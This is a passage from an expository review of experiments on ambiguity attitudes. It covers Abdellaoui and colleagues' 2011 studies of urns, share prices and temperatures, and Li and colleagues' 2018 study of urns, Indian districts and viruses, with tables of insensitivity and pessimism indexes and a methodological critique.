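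The median power was 1.05 for the known urn and 1.09 for the unknown one. Neither differed significantly from 1 (p = 0.539 and 0.175), and they did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.902). The economist Vernon Smith and others had suggested explaining Ellsberg's choices through utility, as if money won from an ambiguous bet had a different value. These students showed no sign of valuing the money differently, but the source of uncertainty did change how much weight they gave to winning.

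Finding no difference does not prove that each student had identical utility for both urns. Still, the researchers relied on this result in their natural-event experiment, where they measured utility with known probabilities only and applied it to every source. This spared participants many questions. Bleichrodt, Grant and Yang (2023) did the same in *Testing Hurwicz Expected Utility* with 48 students in Australia, and the students' median utility power was 0.97, again close to 1.

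### From certainty equivalents to weights

Once r is known, the other weights follow directly. Since u(25) = 1 and u(0) = 0, a bet of €25 on j colours has the value w_S(j/8). The certainty equivalent CE has the same value as the bet, so

w_S(j/8) = (CE/25)^r.

If the student with a certainty equivalent of €20.50 was betting on seven colours from the unknown urn, and her r is the median, 1.09, then CE/25 is 0.82 and her weight is 0.82^1.09 = 0.81. If she values the same bet on the known urn at €23.50, with r = 1.05, her weight is 0.94^1.05 = 0.94. The probability is 0.875 in both cases, so she gives the event less weight than its probability for the unknown urn and more for the known urn.

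Utility hardly matters in this example, where setting r = 1 would change the weight for the unknown urn from 0.81 to 0.82. It matters more for students whose r is far from 1. A certainty equivalent of half the prize implies a weight of 0.50 if r is 1 and 0.35 if r is 1.5.

### The weights for the two urns

The table gives the weights at all seven levels of likelihood. The last column gives the p-value for the difference between the urns.

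| Winning colours | Known urn, median | Unknown urn, median | Known urn, mean | Unknown urn, mean | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.339 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.231 |
| 3 of 8 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.187 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.066 |
| 5 of 8 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.007 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.001 |
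| 7 of 8 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.75 | below 0.001 |

The weights for the two urns differ significantly only for probabilities above one half. With seven winning colours, the median weight is 0.94 for the known urn and 0.82 for the unknown one, while with one winning colour both medians are 0.19. Expected utility fails even for the known urn, because students gave one, two or three winning colours significantly more weight than their probabilities. From four colours upwards, their average weights for the known urn were close to the probabilities. For the unknown urn, they gave too much weight to one colour and too little to five or more.

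Straight lines fitted to each student's weights give the two indexes. The insensitivity index a was 0.19 for the known urn and 0.31 for the unknown one. Both are significantly above zero, and they differ significantly from each other. The pessimism index b was −0.08 for the known urn, which means slight optimism, and 0.04 for the unknown urn. Neither differs significantly from zero, but the difference between them is significant.

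Readers can check the pessimism figures from the table. Because the seven probabilities average one half, the pessimism index b equals 1 minus twice the average weight. The mean weights average 0.539 for the known urn and 0.479 for the unknown urn, so b is −0.08 for the known urn and 0.04 for the unknown one.

The indexes of insensitivity and pessimism were both 0.12 higher for the unknown urn than for the urn with known probabilities. This shows that people respond less to likelihood when they don't know the probabilities, which fits what Tversky and Fox had found for sport and weather. It does not show that sensitivity differs between two ambiguous sources, such as a share price and a temperature, because only one of the urns was ambiguous.

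### Why the gap opens only at high probabilities

The indexes also explain why the students seemed indifferent to ambiguity when the chance of winning was low. The unknown urn's higher pessimism lowers its weights by 0.06 at every probability p, half the difference in b. Its higher insensitivity changes them by 0.12 × (0.5 − p), which raises the weight of one colour by 0.045 and lowers the weight of seven colours by the same amount. The two effects nearly cancel at one colour, leaving a gap of 0.015, but add up to 0.105 at seven colours. The gaps between the mean weights in the table are somewhat larger, at 0.03 and 0.12, but they also widen from one colour to seven.

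The indexes imply the lines 0.135 + 0.81p for the known urn and 0.135 + 0.69p for the unknown one. These have the same intercept and differ by 0.12p, so the cancellation is almost exact near p = 0.

The lines also give an estimate of the attitude to ambiguity alone, separate from the attitude to risk that both source functions contain. Setting 0.135 + 0.81m equal to 0.135 + 0.69p gives a matching probability m of about 0.85p. On average, then, subjects valued a bet on seven colours from the unknown urn about as much as a known 75 percent chance of the same prize, and a bet on one colour about as much as a known 11 percent chance. Both indexes are about 0.15 for these matching probabilities.

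At four colours the mean gap is 0.04, which is not statistically significant, so the students would have looked almost neutral to ambiguity if the experiment had used only fifty-fifty bets.

Because every student priced bets on both urns, part of the difference in pessimism may be due to the comparison effect that Fox and Tversky described. The experiment had no groups who saw only one urn, so it cannot show how large that part is.

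### Three students

Individual students varied widely. At seven colours, the middle half of the weights ran from 0.80 to 0.99 for the known urn and from 0.63 to 0.93 for the unknown one. To describe individual curves, Abdellaoui and colleagues also fitted a function that Drazen Prelec proposed in 1998:

w_S(p) = (exp(−(−ln p)^α))^β.

A lower α flattens the middle of the curve, much as a higher index a does, and a higher β lowers the whole curve, much as a higher index b does. The median α fell from 0.85 for the known urn to 0.64 for the unknown urn, and the median β rose from 0.93 to 1.03. The researchers preferred a and b for their statistical tests because α affects pessimism as well as insensitivity, but tests on α and β gave similar results.

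They picked out three students to show how different the curves can be. The table gives the weights that follow from each student's fitted α and β.

| Student | Urn | α | β | p = 1/8 | p = 1/2 | p = 7/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject 2 | Known | 0.70 | 1.41 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Subject 2 | Unknown | 0.34 | 1.50 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Subject 44 | Known | 0.48 | 1.01 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
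| Subject 44 | Unknown | 0.46 | 2.12 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Subject 66 | Known | 0.29 | 1.60 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Subject 66 | Unknown | 0.30 | 1.25 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.51 |

Subject 2 is mainly pessimistic about the known urn and much less sensitive to likelihood for the unknown one. This student prefers the unknown urn when only one colour wins and strongly prefers the known urn when seven do. Subject 44 has almost the same sensitivity for both urns but is far more pessimistic about the unknown urn, so avoids it at every level of likelihood. Subject 66 is pessimistic and very insensitive to likelihood for both urns, yet prefers the unknown urn throughout.

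For subject 2 the main change is in sensitivity, and for subjects 44 and 66 it is in pessimism, in opposite directions. The group indexes average over such differences, so equal changes in the two indexes do not mean that the typical student changed equally in both.

### Reanalysis and replication

Bleichrodt and his co-authors used the 2011 data to test a theory by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, in which a person's aversion to ambiguity is the same for every source but the amount of ambiguity she perceives can vary. In the *Supplement to “Testing Hurwicz Expected Utility”* (2023), they fitted a weighting function with separate parameters for aversion and perceived ambiguity. They rejected equal aversion for the two urns (p = 0.004), which supports the earlier finding that aversion differs between them.

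They suspect the measurement because Abdellaoui and his co-authors estimated a separate utility function for each urn, and errors in the two estimates could have distorted the two sets of weights in different directions. This is possible, particularly for students whose utility functions had extreme powers. But the median powers were almost the same for both urns, and random errors would be more likely to make the comparison between the urns less precise than to lower the weights for one of them. Estimating a single utility function per student would test this directly.

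In the reanalysis, the straight lines behind a and b fit worse than any of the three curved functions that Bleichrodt and his co-authors tried. For the unknown urn, the sum of squared errors was 3.36 for the lines and 1.59 for Prelec's curve. The lines are still a convenient summary of the weights, and Prelec's parameters led to the same conclusions. The participants all came from one French engineering school, so they are a narrower group than the people who face ambiguous choices.

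Gawryluk and Krawczyk (2019), in *Additional deliberation reduces pessimism*, ran a similar experiment in Warsaw with virtual urns of eight balls in the same design. They analysed 151 participants, about a quarter of whom were not students. Participants typed in the value of each bet instead of choosing from a series of sure amounts. Their weights were again generally lower for the unknown urn than for the known one, and the differences were largest at high probabilities.

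Most of these participants answered each question twice, first quickly, after a median of about six seconds, and then after more thought. They changed 23 percent of their first answers. The second answers were less pessimistic, especially for the unknown urn. The aversion measured in such an experiment therefore depends partly on how long people think before answering.

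## Stock prices, Paris temperature and foreign temperature (2011)

In their second experiment, which used natural sources of uncertainty, Abdellaoui and his co-authors first had to find out what each student believed, because share prices and the weather lack the symmetry of coloured balls.

Sixty-two students took part, and each bet on three sources: the change in the CAC40, the main index of French share prices; the temperature in Paris; and the temperature in a remote country. The researchers drew a different country at random for each student, so that students could not learn about it from each other. All the bets concerned 31 May 2006, about three months after the experiment, and the usual prize was €1,000.

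Every student received €20 for taking part. Half of them made only hypothetical choices. From the other 31, the researchers picked one student at random at the end and played one of that student's choices for real.

### Finding equally likely events by bisection

Suppose the source of uncertainty is the temperature in Paris at 1 p.m. on 31 May. A student chooses between winning €1,000 if it is above 12 degrees and winning €1,000 if it is 12 degrees or below, and she takes the first bet. When the dividing line is 28 degrees, she prefers the bet on the lower range. There must be a temperature between 12 and 28 at which she finds the two bets equally good. The researcher tries the midpoint, 20, and she bets on "20 or below", so that temperature must be between 12 and 20. She bets on "above" at 16 and again at 18, and is indifferent at 19. The method is called bisection because each choice halves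 the remaining range.

Her indifference reveals a probability. The two bets have the same prize, so they must have the same decision weight, and if the source is uniform this means

w_S(P(19 or below)) = w_S(P(above 19)).

The source function w_S rises with probability, so the two probabilities are equal. They add up to 1, so each is 0.5. The student may dislike betting on the weather or have an unusual utility of money, but either would affect both bets alike. She never has to state a probability or compare the weather with a known chance.

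The same procedure then splits each half. Say she finds "16 or below" as good as "between 16 and 19", and "between 19 and 22" as good as "above 22". Each of these four ranges then has a probability of 0.25. Splitting the two outer ranges again, at 14 and 25 degrees, gives events with a probability of 0.125. She believes that the temperature will be at most 14 degrees with probability 0.125, at most 16 with 0.25, at most 19 with 0.5, at most 22 with 0.75 and at most 25 with 0.875. Abdellaoui and colleagues did not split the two middle quarters, to ask the students fewer questions and because earlier research suggested that the most interesting behaviour occurs at extreme probabilities.

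Baillon had used this design first, in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities Through Exchangeable Events* (2008). He found that source preference did not distort the probabilities, as expected when both bets concern the same source. He also found signs that the probabilities may not add up properly, which is a problem for the tests described below.

Another weakness is that the questions are chained, so a mistake about the first balance point carries over into all the later ones. A student could also exploit the chaining. If she pretends that her balance point is 25 degrees, a later bet on "the lower half" will pay whenever the temperature is 25 or below, which she considers very likely. Cerroni, Notaro and Shaw, in *Eliciting and estimating valid subjective probabilities*, designed a laboratory experiment to test the hypothesis that people who know about the chaining answer strategically and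 people who don't state their real beliefs. In the 2011 experiment the incentive to answer strategically was weak, since only one student in 31 would be paid for a choice. The students' answers about Paris were also no higher than the historical temperatures, as they would have been if students had exaggerated in this way.

### Uniformity and its tests

Equal weights imply equal probabilities only if uniformity holds. Under uniformity, a student who is equally willing to bet on a cold day and on a mild one also treats the two events as interchangeable in every other bet. Her answers then reveal probabilities because, as Chew, Sagi and Wang (2021) write in *A Parsimonious Theory of Subjective Theory*, "exchangeable events have the same subjective probability".

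Natural sources can easily fail this condition. A student might know a lot about heatwaves and nothing about cold spells, and prefer bets on heat for that reason, as Heath and Tversky's students preferred to bet on the games they knew about. The bisection procedure would still produce numbers for her, but they would mix up her beliefs with her taste for certain events. The researchers therefore asked extra questions whose answers uniformity predicts. For the student in the example, these would be:

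- Where is the balance point within the range from 16 to 22 degrees? Its two halves both have a probability of 0.25, so the answer should again be 19.
- Does she prefer to bet on "14 or below" or on "above 25"? Both have a probability of one eighth, so she should be indifferent. The same goes for "between 14 and 16" and "between 22 and 25".
- What sure amounts does she find as good as €1,000 on "19 or below" and €1,000 on "above 19"? They should be equal.

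The researchers also repeated the first measurement, solely to check whether students answered consistently. They did, with a correlation above 0.85 between the two balance points for every source in both groups.

Three sources and two groups gave six cases to test. The tests found no violation in five of them. The exception was foreign temperature in the hypothetical group, where the balance point of the middle range differed significantly from the original one (p = 0.04). The researchers dropped this case from their analysis of attitudes.

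A single failure of this size is weak evidence against uniformity. If all six cases were uniform and the tests independent, about 26 percent of such experiments would still produce at least one result below 0.05 by chance, and this counts only one of the several kinds of test. Abdellaoui and colleagues said they dropped the case to err on the side of caution. They lost little by doing so, because all three sources remained in the group with real payment.

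The five passes are weaker evidence than they seem. Each group had only about 30 students, so the tests could miss moderate violations. They also looked at group averages and majorities, where one student's liking for hot days can cancel out another's liking for cold ones. The correlations between the two balance points were above 0.90 in all but one case, which shows that individual students were fairly consistent. But for foreign temperature, a high correlation is partly automatic because some students judged cold countries and others judged hot ones.

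All these tests involved single ranges. Uniformity also requires that a student be indifferent between betting on "16 to 22 degrees" and on "below 16 or above 22", because each has a probability of one half. Baillon tested such bets and found that people underrate the single range relative to the two-part event. Abdellaoui and colleagues suggest that such violations come from how people perceive an event described in parts, and do not mean that some parts of the source are more ambiguous than others. Either way, the 2011 results apply to bets on one continuous range.

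### The students' beliefs and utility

The probabilities that the researchers inferred from the students' bets on Paris temperature were close to the frequencies recorded on that date between 1900 and 2006. The students were less accurate about shares. They considered a rise in the CAC40 more likely than a fall, and they expected large changes, especially large gains, more often than these occurred in 2006. The researchers did not combine the students' beliefs about foreign temperature, because each student had judged a different place.

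The researchers needed each student's utility to get from probabilities to weights. They estimated it from five bets with known fifty-fifty odds, such as €1,000 or €500, again assuming a power function. The median power was 0.75 in the group with real payment and 0.92 in the hypothetical group, but the difference was not significant. The researchers used each student's power for all three natural sources and derived the weights from certainty equivalents, as they had for the urns.

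### Average attitudes with real payment

Students on average gave too much weight to unlikely events and too little to likely ones for all four sources, including known odds. The table shows the two indexes that Abdellaoui and colleagues fitted to the group averages, and the weights implied by the corresponding straight lines.

| Source | Insensitivity a | Pessimism b | p = 1/8 | p = 1/2 | p = 7/8 |
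|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known odds | 0.30 | −0.11 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Paris temperature | 0.39 | −0.01 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| CAC40 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Foreign temperature | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.74 |

The students were slightly optimistic about known odds, roughly neutral about Paris temperature and slightly pessimistic about the CAC40 and foreign temperature. The line for foreign temperature runs almost parallel to the line for known odds, about 0.08 to 0.09 below it. The lines for Paris and the CAC40 start close to the line for known odds and drop further below it as the probability rises. Students gave foreign temperature significantly less weight than known odds at every probability. For Paris, the weight was significantly lower only at probabilities above one half, and for the CAC40 only above one half and at one eighth.

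The chart of average curves in the published article contradicts one of these figures. It also gives the parameters of Prelec's curved function, which imply nearly the same indexes as the straight lines for known odds, Paris temperature and foreign temperature. For the CAC40, however, the chart gives α = 0.76, which would imply an insensitivity of only about 0.18, not 0.41. This is probably a misprint, because a value of about 0.50 would fit both the index of 0.41 and the article's description of the CAC40 curve as bending more than the curve for foreign temperature. The 2010 manuscript also gives 0.76.

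The paper also concludes that people will be more open to both insurance and long shots, and will respond less to new information, for foreign temperature than for the other two natural sources. Those are the effects of high insensitivity, but foreign temperature has the lowest insensitivity of the three. The indexes and the tests on separate weights agree, so that conclusion is more likely to be wrong than the labels.

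### Does aversion vary while sensitivity stays the same?

The researchers computed both indexes for each student and tested whether they differed across sources. Pessimism clearly differed, but insensitivity did not differ significantly at the 5 percent level after the Huynh-Feldt correction, which makes the test stricter when the differences between sources vary more across students for some pairs than for others. This result led to the early view that changing the source changes how much people dislike uncertainty but not how sensitive they are to likelihood.

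The evidence for the first half of that view comes mainly from the contrast with known odds. Students were significantly more pessimistic about each natural source than about known odds. But when the researchers compared the weights for the three natural sources alone, they found significant differences only at a probability of 0.25. In pairwise comparisons of the natural sources, only Paris and foreign temperature differed significantly, and only at probabilities below one half. The researchers do not specify whether their test on the pessimism index included known odds. If it did, the result may show little more than that people prefer known probabilities, which was already familiar from Ellsberg's work.

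A non-significant difference is not evidence that two things are equal. Average insensitivity was 0.11 higher for the CAC40 and 0.09 higher for Paris than for known odds. In the urn experiment, a gap of 0.12 between the two urns was significant, but that experiment had 66 usable students and the individual analysis here had 29. If attitudes vary as much from person to person in both, the margin of error here is about one and a half times as large. It is probably larger than that, because the researchers found more variation between students for natural sources than for risk. They could easily have missed a gap as large as the one between the urns.

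The average indexes for the three natural sources even suggest the opposite of the early view. Insensitivity ranges from 0.29 to 0.41, and pessimism only from −0.01 to 0.06. These averages come without margins of error, so they can't establish that sensitivity varies more than aversion. The students were also more sensitive to foreign temperatures than to those in Paris, which is not what one would expect if insensitivity rises with unfamiliarity. By contrast, students in Tversky and Fox's experiments were somewhat less sensitive to the temperature in Beijing than to that in San Francisco.

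### Taking out the attitude to risk

As with the urns, the fitted lines give matching probabilities, which capture the attitude to ambiguity alone. The line is 0.205 + 0.70p for known odds and 0.18 + 0.59p for the CAC40. A CAC40 event of probability one half therefore has a weight of 0.475, the same as a known chance of about 39 percent. For an event of probability one half, the matching probability is 43 percent for Paris temperature and 38 percent for foreign temperature.

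Doing this for the whole line gives the indexes of ambiguity attitude:

| Source | a-insensitivity | Aversion b |
|---|---|---|
| Paris temperature | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| CAC40 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Foreign temperature | −0.01 | 0.24 |

The average student appears averse to ambiguity for all three sources, and more so for the CAC40 and foreign temperature than for Paris temperature. A-insensitivity is similar for Paris temperature and the CAC40 and absent for foreign temperature. These figures are ratios of rounded group averages, so differences of a few hundredths are not meaningful. Even so, removing the attitude to risk does not make sensitivity look more stable across sources.

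### Who is pessimistic and who is insensitive

The students ranked more consistently across sources on pessimism than on insensitivity. Pessimism about known odds correlated with pessimism about each natural source at 0.78 to 0.86. The corresponding correlations for insensitivity were 0.50 to 0.72.

With 29 students, these correlations are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.16 to 0.73 for the correlation of 0.50, and about 0.58 to 0.89 for the correlation of 0.78. Attitude to risk also raises all of the correlations, because it is part of both indexes being compared.

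The utility estimates may have raised the correlations, especially for pessimism. The researchers estimated one power per student and used it for all the sources, so an error in it shifts all of that student's weights in the same direction. Suppose a student values a €1,000 bet at €400. The weight is 0.50 if the power is 0.75 and 0.42 if it is 0.95. If the estimated power is too high, she will look too pessimistic about known odds, the CAC40, Paris temperature and foreign temperature. The slope of her curve, and so her insensitivity, changes much less.

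Errors in pricing the bets weaken correlations. The researchers derived each weight from a single certainty equivalent, and the prices students gave to bets on the two equally likely halves of a source had correlations as low as about 0.5. Some of the apparent instability in insensitivity is therefore probably noise.

Abdellaoui and colleagues argued that the differences between sources were more than noise because many were significant, their directions matched earlier findings, and a separate analysis that allowed for random errors in choice gave the same results. This argument is convincing for the differences between known odds and the natural sources, which were significant, but less convincing for the differences among the natural sources.

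The paper uses one student, subject 2, to illustrate variation within a person that an average over 29 students does not show. He thought hard about every question and took almost two hours. His insensitivity was 0.42 for known odds and between 0.75 and 0.80 for the three natural sources. His pessimism was about the same for known odds (0.13) and Paris (0.12), but 0.30 for the CAC40 and 0.55 for foreign temperature. For an event of probability 7/8, the straight lines give him weights of 0.65 for known odds, 0.52 for Paris, 0.43 for the CAC40 and 0.32 for foreign temperature. His sensitivity was lower when the probabilities were unknown, and his pessimism then depended on which natural source he was betting on.

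Students differed more from one another than the sources did on average. Subjects 2 and 18 were equally insensitive to the likelihood of Paris temperatures, with an insensitivity index of 0.78, but subject 18 was far more pessimistic, with a pessimism index of 0.69. Subject 22 was optimistic, with a pessimism index of −0.30. The researchers chose these students because their curves were clearly distinct, so they show the extremes of the group and give little information about typical students.

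### Real and hypothetical payment

In the hypothetical group, choices were noisier and source functions did not differ significantly between sources. All the evidence for source dependence in this experiment therefore comes from the group with real payment. Noise may explain the lack of significant differences in the hypothetical group, but the article reports no test of whether the differences between sources were larger with real payment.

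Insensitivity was significantly higher in the group with real payment for the CAC40 and foreign temperature, and nearly so for Paris temperature (p = 0.053), while pessimism did not differ between the groups. The comparison for foreign temperature deserves less trust because it uses the case that had failed the uniformity test. It is also unclear why real payment would make people respond less to likelihood. The two groups took part at different times, so they may have differed in other ways.

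Paying one student in 31 is a weaker incentive than in the urn experiment, where every student knew that one of their choices would count. Baltussen and his co-authors found in 2012 that paying only some participants reduced risk aversion in a complex task with several stages, according to the abstract reprinted in Wakker's *Papers, Books, & Their Abstracts*. Earlier tests had found no such problem with simple, one-stage choices, and the bets on shares and temperatures were of this kind.

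The authors write in their introduction that, within one person, aversion and insensitivity "vary widely between different sources of uncertainty", so they did not conclude that sensitivity is the same for every source. Their statistical test supports the claim for aversion, and individual cases such as subject 2 support it for both. Testing whether sensitivity differs between natural sources takes many more than 29 people, and a way to measure attitudes that does not depend on a long chain of questions about beliefs.

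## Urns, Indian districts and viruses (2018)

The 2011 experiments measured attitudes to urns and to natural sources in different groups of students, and every bet was for money. In *The Rich Domain of Ambiguity Explored*, Li, Müller and colleagues (2018) measured the same 66 students' attitudes to an urn and two less artificial sources. They also varied what the students could win, so they could test whether ambiguity attitudes depend more on the source or on the outcome. To avoid long chains of questions about beliefs, they gave each source ten events that the students had no reason to think differed in likelihood.

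### Five treatments

The participants were students at Erasmus University Rotterdam, and each went through all five treatments.

| Treatment | Source of uncertainty | Good outcome | Bad outcome | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urn, money | Colour of a ball | €500 | Nothing | Real |
| Urn, weeks | Colour of a ball | €250 now | €250 in eight weeks | Real |
| Urn, years | Colour of a ball | €5,000 now | €5,000 in ten years | Hypothetical |
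| Districts | Home district of a child in India | €500 | Nothing | Real |
| Viruses | Virus causing a disease | 50 more years in good health | One more year in good health | Hypothetical |

The unknown urn held 100 balls in up to ten colours. A secretary had filled it, so the experimenters did not know its contents either. Each student picked one, three or five winning colours and compared the unknown urn with urns of known composition. She then did the same with the remaining nine, seven or five colours as the winners. This gave six measurements per treatment, two of them for five colours.

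In the district treatment, students saw a photo of a child whose schooling a charity in rural India had paid for. The child came from one of 100 villages spread over ten named districts, and students bet on which district it was. Winnings went to the student, not the charity. Li and colleagues chose the story to arouse warm feelings, which they expected to make the bets more attractive.

In the virus condition, students imagined having a disease caused by one of ten viruses, with no way to find out which. One treatment had a known success rate. The other contained supplements against some of the ten viruses and worked only if these included the virus causing the disease.

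The beliefs in all five treatments are inferred from symmetry. A student who knows nothing that distinguishes the ten districts should consider them equally likely, so each has an a-neutral probability of 0.1 and any three together have 0.3. The two measurements for five winning events are a partial check on this assumption, because a student with favourite colours or districts would value her chosen five more than the other five. The two measurements did not differ significantly in any treatment.

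### Finding a matching probability in two steps

Suppose a student bets on yellow, orange and red. The first list has 11 rows, and in each row she chooses between the unknown urn and a known urn with 0, 10, 20, ..., 100 winning balls. She prefers the unknown urn up to 30 winning balls and the known urn from 40. A second list offers known urns with 31 to 39 winning balls. If she switches between 35 and 36, her matching probability is 0.355. Her 20 choices reveal her preference between the unknown urn and each of the 101 possible known urns.

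The researchers drew one student from each of the three sessions for real payment. If the draw selected a real treatment, they picked one of the 101 known urns at random and gave the student whichever option her answers implied, even if that urn had not appeared on her lists. She could not gain by giving false answers on the first list to get a better second list. If the draw selected a hypothetical treatment, she received a flat €250.

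Earlier examples of matching probabilities assumed that losing pays nothing. Here the bad outcome can be a payment in eight weeks or one more year of life, but the attitude to risk still cancels out. If W(E) is the weight of the ambiguous event, w the weighting function for known probabilities and m the matching probability, indifference means

W(E)u(good) + (1 − W(E))u(bad) = w(m)u(good) + (1 − w(m))u(bad).

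As long as the good outcome is better than the bad one, this holds only if W(E) = w(m). The utilities drop out, so researchers can compare bets on money with bets on years of life. The function w may change with the outcome; Rottenstreich and Hsee found in 2001 that people weight known probabilities differently when the outcome is emotional. Such a change would affect the known and ambiguous options in the same way, so the matching probability would still isolate the attitude to ambiguity.

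### A new source changed attitudes and a new outcome did not

Li and colleagues fitted a straight line through the matching probabilities in each treatment, pooled across all students, and computed the two indexes from it. They also counted violations of monotonicity, cases in which a student gave a lower matching probability to a larger number of winning events.

| Treatment | Aversion b | Insensitivity a | Violations of monotonicity |
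|---|---|---|---|
| Urn, money | 0.15 | 0.81 | 25% |
| Urn, weeks | 0.16 | 0.80 | 28% |
| Urn, years | 0.13 | 0.83 | 27% |
| Districts | 0.04 | 0.55 | 19% |
| Viruses | 0.03 | 0.34 | 14% |

The three urn treatments gave nearly the same results, with no significant differences in either index (p > 0.5 for both). When the researchers kept the €500 prize but replaced the urn with districts, aversion fell to a level not significantly different from zero, and insensitivity fell by 0.26 (p < 0.001). Insensitivity fell again from districts to viruses (p < 0.01), while aversion did not change significantly (p = 0.84).

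The students responded weakly to the urn, as the median matching probabilities in the table show. These follow from the median gaps that Li and colleagues report.

| A-neutral probability | Urn, money | Urn, weeks | Urn, years | Districts | Viruses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.345 | 0.345 | 0.380 | 0.185 | 0.105 |
| 0.3 | 0.365 | 0.400 | 0.405 | 0.350 | 0.305 |
| 0.5 | 0.465 | 0.490 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.505 |
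| 0.7 | 0.470 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.600 | 0.705 |
| 0.9 | 0.470 | 0.495 | 0.490 | 0.695 | 0.905 |

With a €500 prize, the median student found a bet on one winning colour in ten as good as a known 34 or 35 percent chance of winning, and a bet on nine winning colours as good as a known chance of only 47 percent. About 88 percent of students sought ambiguity with one winning colour, and 97 percent avoided it with nine. Because the prize was the same in both cases, models such as the smooth model, which make attitudes to ambiguity depend only on the value of the outcomes, cannot produce this reversal. *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses* (Baillon and Bleichrodt, 2015) had found the same reversal for gains in bets on stock indexes, and the opposite one for losses.

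Li and colleagues have good evidence that ambiguity attitudes do not depend on whether the outcome is money or waiting time, because they tested both on the same urn. The evidence does not extend to length of life, which they combined only with the viruses. They say that a design with every source and every outcome would have been too large for one paper.

### What it does to the idea of a stable sensitivity

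The slopes of the fitted lines were 0.19 for the urn, 0.45 for the districts and 0.66 for the viruses, which indicates that sensitivity differed across sources. The 2011 experiment with share prices and temperatures had suggested that only aversion differs, which would make the slopes equal. The larger sample helped to detect the differences, since the 2011 result was based on 29 students, but they were also much larger than any in that experiment.

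The comparison of districts with the urn is the cleanest evidence, because the prize, payment and measurement method were the same for both. Both parts of the attitude differed between the urn and the districts, but only sensitivity differed between the districts and the viruses.

The students' ranking also changed with the source. The table shows how each index correlates with the same index for the urn with money.

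| Index | Urn, weeks | Urn, years | Districts | Viruses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aversion b | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Insensitivity a | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.06 |

Two measurements on the same urn correlated at only about 0.5 to 0.6, so measurement error is large, and even a perfectly stable attitude would not have produced correlations much above that level. Students' aversion to the urn correlated with their aversion to each of the other two sources at a little under half that level. Their insensitivity to the urn correlated somewhat more strongly with their insensitivity to districts (0.32) but barely with their insensitivity to viruses (0.06). With 66 students, these estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.52 for districts and from about −0.19 to 0.30 for viruses.

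Students' insensitivity to districts and their insensitivity to viruses correlated at 0.36, so insensitivity is not purely a reaction to one source. But the urn, the standard instrument for measuring insensitivity, poorly predicted how students handled the viruses.

### Which curve fits matching probabilities best

Researchers had compared curves for weighting known probabilities in dozens of studies. Li and colleagues made the comparison for ambiguity, using three families with two parameters each. One was the straight line with jumps at the ends, and another was Prelec's curve, which Abdellaoui and his co-authors had fitted to their urns. The third, from William Goldstein and Hillel Einhorn, is

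m(p) = βp^α / (βp^α + (1 − p)^α),

where a lower α flattens the curve and a lower β lowers it. The table gives the fit by Akaike's information criterion, which rewards accuracy and penalises extra parameters. Lower values are better.

| Family | Urn, money | Urn, weeks | Urn, years | Districts | Viruses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neo-additive | −281.1 | −148.7 | −201.2 | −250.2 | −167.2 |
| Goldstein–Einhorn | −280.1 | −148.6 | −200.6 | −248.6 | −164.8 |
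| Prelec | −277.9 | −148.0 | −199.0 | −243.8 | −164.1 |

According to the article's abstract, Goldstein–Einhorn is the best family for ambiguity, but the straight line has the best value in all five treatments. It leads Goldstein–Einhorn by 0.1 to 2.4 points, which is too small a difference to matter much. Single-parameter families did clearly worse because they capture only insensitivity or mix it with aversion.

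The choice of curve affects whether aversion appears to depend on the source. Goldstein–Einhorn's β rises from 0.74 for the urn to 0.92 for districts and 0.93 for viruses, which means less aversion. Prelec's β changes little, with values of 0.91, 0.86 and 0.92 for the same three sources. A researcher who used only Prelec's curve and read β as aversion would conclude that the source affected only sensitivity.

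The reason is that Prelec's α also reflects some of the aversion that β is meant to measure. At a probability of one half, Goldstein–Einhorn's curve has the value β/(1 + β), whatever α is, while the value of Prelec's curve depends on both parameters. With β fixed at 0.91, raising α from 0.14 to 0.56, as from the urn to the viruses, lifts the matching probability for an even chance from 0.42 to 0.48, so the fall in aversion appears as a rise in α.

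### Is natural ambiguity handled more rationally?

Li and colleagues define rationality as ambiguity neutrality and respect for monotonicity, and conclude that people come closer to it for natural uncertainties than for artificial ones. Not everyone accepts that rationality requires ambiguity neutrality, since some of Ellsberg's sophisticated subjects remained ambiguity averse after reflection. Monotonicity is less controversial, because a student who values a bet with three winning colours more than one with five from the same urn has made a mistake under almost any theory.

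The fall in these mistakes from 25 to 14 percent largely reflects the urn's flatter line, which the insensitivity index already measures, so it is not separate evidence of better reasoning. Two extra winning colours raise the fitted matching probability by only 0.04 for the urn, while two extra viruses raise it by 0.13. If students make random errors of a few hundredths in both cases, the errors will often reverse the order for the urn but seldom for the viruses.

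Besides using a more natural source than the urn, the virus treatment was hypothetical and changed the outcome. Li and colleagues address the concern about hypothetical choice with the urn treatment in years, which was also hypothetical and gave the same results as the treatment in weeks with real payment. This is reasonable evidence that hypothetical choice does not matter for urns, but it cannot show that students answer a hypothetical medical question as they would answer a real one. The researchers suggest two explanations that concern the outcome as much as the source: students were better motivated by questions about health, and they may have seen an early death as a loss, for which people are usually less averse to ambiguity.

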